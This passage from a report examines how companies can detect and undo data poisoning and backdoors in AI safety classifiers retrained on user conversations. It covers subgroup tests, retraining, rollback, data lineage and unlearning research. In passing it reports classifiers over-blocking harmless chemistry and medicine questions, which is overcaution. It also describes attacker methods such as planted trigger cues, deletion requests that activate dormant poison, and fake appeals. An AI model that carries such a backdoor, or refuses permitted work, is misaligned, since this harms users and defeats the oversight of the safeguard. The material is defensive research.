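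Two research tools automate parts of this search. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) argues that an overall score is too coarse to show which behaviour got worse, and that one failed test is too weak a signal. Its method groups related tests on which the old version performs consistently, runs a few from each group on the new version, and ranks the groups by how likely the new version is to perform worse on them. The method beat random ranking on coding agents, but the paper does not test it on safety classifiers.

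*Tempo* (2025) searches for groups defined by rules and lets people compare them across models and over time. It needs features with distinct categories, so a company would first have to tag each conversation with its language, format and subject.

Among thousands of groups, some will look worse by chance, so the company needs fresh examples to confirm each finding. The search also covers only stored conversations, and a back door triggered by a phrase ordinary users never type will not change the verdict on any of them.

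### Retraining without suspect accounts

If a test fails, or if some accounts look coordinated, the company can train a second copy of the classifier without those accounts' data. A drop in tenancy flags from 196 to 2 would be strong evidence that the accounts supplied the poisoned data. Training runs can differ by chance even on the same data, so the company should train each version more than once. This is practical for a classifier like Anthropic's, which took under an hour to train, but probably not for a large chat model.

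The method fails if the company identifies too few of the hostile accounts. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, attackers manipulated 1% of the training data, and removing 80% of the manipulated examples and retraining did not remove the harm. The method also fails if copies of the manipulated examples remain. *Data Duplication* (2025) removed poisoned images from a training set but left their duplicates, and after retraining from scratch the back door still worked 99.6% of the time. In rapid response, the variants generated from a hostile jailbreak act as copies, so the company has to remove them too.

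### A limited release, then appeals

Before releasing the new version to everyone, the company can give it to 1% of users, chosen at random. On a service with a million harmless conversations a day, about ten tenancy questions would reach the new version daily. In a week it would wrongly flag about 69 of them, while the old version would have flagged fewer than one. The company could also run the new version on all traffic without letting it block anything, which is called a shadow deployment. This would test it on 1,000 tenancy questions a day and harm no users, but it takes more computing power and can't show how people react.

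Either trial delays protection against the jailbreak that prompted the update. An attacker with a back door can also wait until the full release to use the cue.

Appeals are a further check if the company sorts them by subject. Suppose one in 100 wrongly blocked users appeals. After the full release, total appeals would rise only from about 100 to 110 a day, but appeals about tenancy law would rise from one every ten days to ten a day. Users can appeal only if they know they were blocked. According to Interconnects, Fable 5 notifies users when its cybersecurity and biology filters act.

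Attackers can send false appeals, just as spammers told Gmail that their messages were not spam. An appeal should therefore prompt a staff check rather than an automatic change. Like other user reports, appeals reveal almost nothing about harm that the safeguard missed.

### Rolling back

Restoring an earlier version is the quickest repair, and it took OpenAI about a day with GPT-4o. A company should decide before release which results will trigger a rollback, because staff under pressure can easily explain away a bad result.

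Rolling back an update also restores the vulnerabilities it fixed. If the update blocked a serious jailbreak, the company needs a temporary substitute, such as a filter for text patterns found in that jailbreak. Attackers might provoke a rollback for this reason, by flooding the company with complaints about a sound update.

The previous version may be poisoned too. If the hostile examples entered the training set three releases ago, going back one release won't remove their effect. Running the tenancy test on every saved version would show when the problem began and which version is safe to restore.

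### What the company has to keep, and what users want deleted

To undo a bad update, a company needs its old weights and the settings used to train them. It also needs data lineage, a record of where each training example came from. That record should include the source conversation, a random code for the account, the date, the labeller, any jailbreak from which a model generated the example, and every release trained on the example. The company also needs to know which accounts are probably linked.

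Without these records, poisoned training data is hard to find afterwards. In *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons*, Li, Li and colleagues started from a single poisoned test example and tried to trace the model's bad behaviour back to the training examples responsible. Even the most advanced existing methods failed to do this reliably.

Keeping old model weights, chats and records of links between accounts conflicts with deleting user data. Old weights still carry the influence of chats that users have since deleted, and links between accounts are themselves sensitive. But if the company discovers an attack 60 days after training and has deleted some of the chats after 30, it can't read what the attacker wrote in them.

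A deletion request can also be part of an attack. *Hidden Poison* describes an attacker who adds a few examples designed to have little effect together, then asks the company to delete some of them. Retraining without the deleted examples makes the rest take effect. In *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025), a later attack that also exploits deletion succeeded over 32% more often than earlier attacks. A company should therefore run its full tests after any retraining prompted by deletion. If one account in a suspicious group asks for deletion, the company should also consider leaving out the whole group's data.

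As a compromise, the company could delete the text and its variants on request but keep the account code, the date and the list of affected releases for a fixed period. It could then identify which releases to distrust and exclude that account's other examples. It should tell users that it keeps this record, and should also set an expiry date for old weights.

### Retraining or unlearning

Once the company knows which examples are poisoned, it can retrain without them, starting from weights saved before the attack. Alternatively, it can use machine unlearning, which alters the existing model to remove the examples' influence with less compute than retraining.

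In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods on a small image classifier and GPT-2, an early language model. None consistently matched retraining across several kinds of attack, even though each method received the full list of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing power used in the original training.

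How well the methods worked depended heavily on the attack. In one experiment, poisoning 1.5% of the images lowered the classifier's accuracy to 81.7%. Further training on clean images raised it to 87.7%, close to the 89.2% that retraining achieved. But further training usually failed against attacks on chosen targets. A standard privacy test, which checks whether a model still recognises deleted examples, made most of the methods look successful when they weren't.

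Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poisoned examples move a model further than ordinary ones do, and in directions that training on clean data doesn't reverse. They found support for both ideas in simple models.

Another common method, gradient ascent, trains the model to stop giving the attacker's answer on poisoned examples. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026) explain in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* that this can make the cue trigger a different answer. A safety classifier has only two answers, so after a careless repair, one that used to block tenancy questions could start passing harmful requests phrased as tenancy questions.

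The paper's own method trains the model to treat a text the same way with and without the cue. In tests on 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack, using models with 66 million to 7 billion parameters, it beat the strongest alternative in 30. Its accuracy on texts containing the cue was often within one or two percentage points of a retrained model's. In the worst case, where the cue was an unusual sentence structure, its accuracy was 46.8%, compared with 78.5% for retraining. The method also has to estimate the cue from examples that look suspicious, so its results depend on the quality of that estimate.

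*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tested whether removing one back door also suppresses others, which matters when a cue is unknown. It studied six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and up to eight known back doors each, removing one at a time. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the back door that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French. Back doors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of other types. A short period of further training on clean text removed none of them.

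Bouger and colleagues suggest that a company could plant its own back door and then remove it, which might also weaken any that attackers had planted. The idea is worth investigating, but their back doors all used a sequence of three unusual words as the cue, and an attacker could choose a very different one.

Unlearning may have an advantage when the company has found only some of the manipulated examples. In the same *Corrective Machine Unlearning* experiments in which retraining failed, one method removed a simple back door after receiving just 10% of them. *Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) improved on that method and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. Companies will rarely find every manipulated example, so the ability to work from a partial set is a better argument for unlearning than saving money.

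For a small safety classifier, retraining from a clean base is still the sensible choice, because it takes little compute and gives more predictable results. A company with a large chat model could save a copy of the weights before each stage that uses conversations, and repeat only the later stages. Unlearning could serve as a temporary repair, provided the repaired model passes every subject test again. It satisfies a deletion request less well, because *The Unseen Threat* (2026) reports that unlearned models can recognise slightly altered versions of deleted examples more often than retrained models do.

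### What the companies disclose

In the table, "silent" means the named documents do not mention poisoning, and "not examined" means the comparison does not cover the relevant documents. A company with either label may still have a defence.

| Company | Testing | Provenance of user data | Poisoning through user data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Offline tests, and jailbreak testing and repair by staff and outsiders, for GPT-6 Astra; scores by type of harm for its moderation model | ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings; real-world data without identifying details for the moderation model | Silent in the OpenAI moderation document and the OpenAI training summary for Astra; full system card not examined |
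| Anthropic | Checks that the Anthropic biology classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests; tests of long conversations that Anthropic updates as attacks change | Feedback, chats flagged for policy violations, and chats from users who opted in | Silent in the biology update; full system cards not examined |
| Google DeepMind | Not examined | Gemini chats and human-preference data | Not examined |
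| Meta | Not examined | Users' interactions with its AI, and data from Facebook and Instagram | Not examined |

Anthropic's entry on provenance comes from its *Model training notice*. Anthropic also discloses that it deliberately chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity for Fable 5.1. It expects the model's classifiers to keep blocking some harmless uses as a result, though fewer than Fable 5's did at launch.

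A company has good reason not to publish its account limits or alarm thresholds, since attackers could plan around them. It could still disclose that it tests each update by subject, or that it can trace training examples to accounts, without helping attackers much. EU law does little to encourage such disclosure. The European Commission's *General FAQ* tells providers to update their training summary after further training on additional data, but the summary form has no section on manipulated user data, although it has one on illegal content.

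Outsiders can run some tests by subject. The website seconds0 tested Fable 5 on 120 questions sorted by exam subject, with Opus 4.8 for comparison. It reports blocks on harmless chemistry and medicine questions, and warns that a single block can stop an automated task involving several agents. Repeating such a test after each update would show which subjects had more or fewer blocks, even if the company published only an average.
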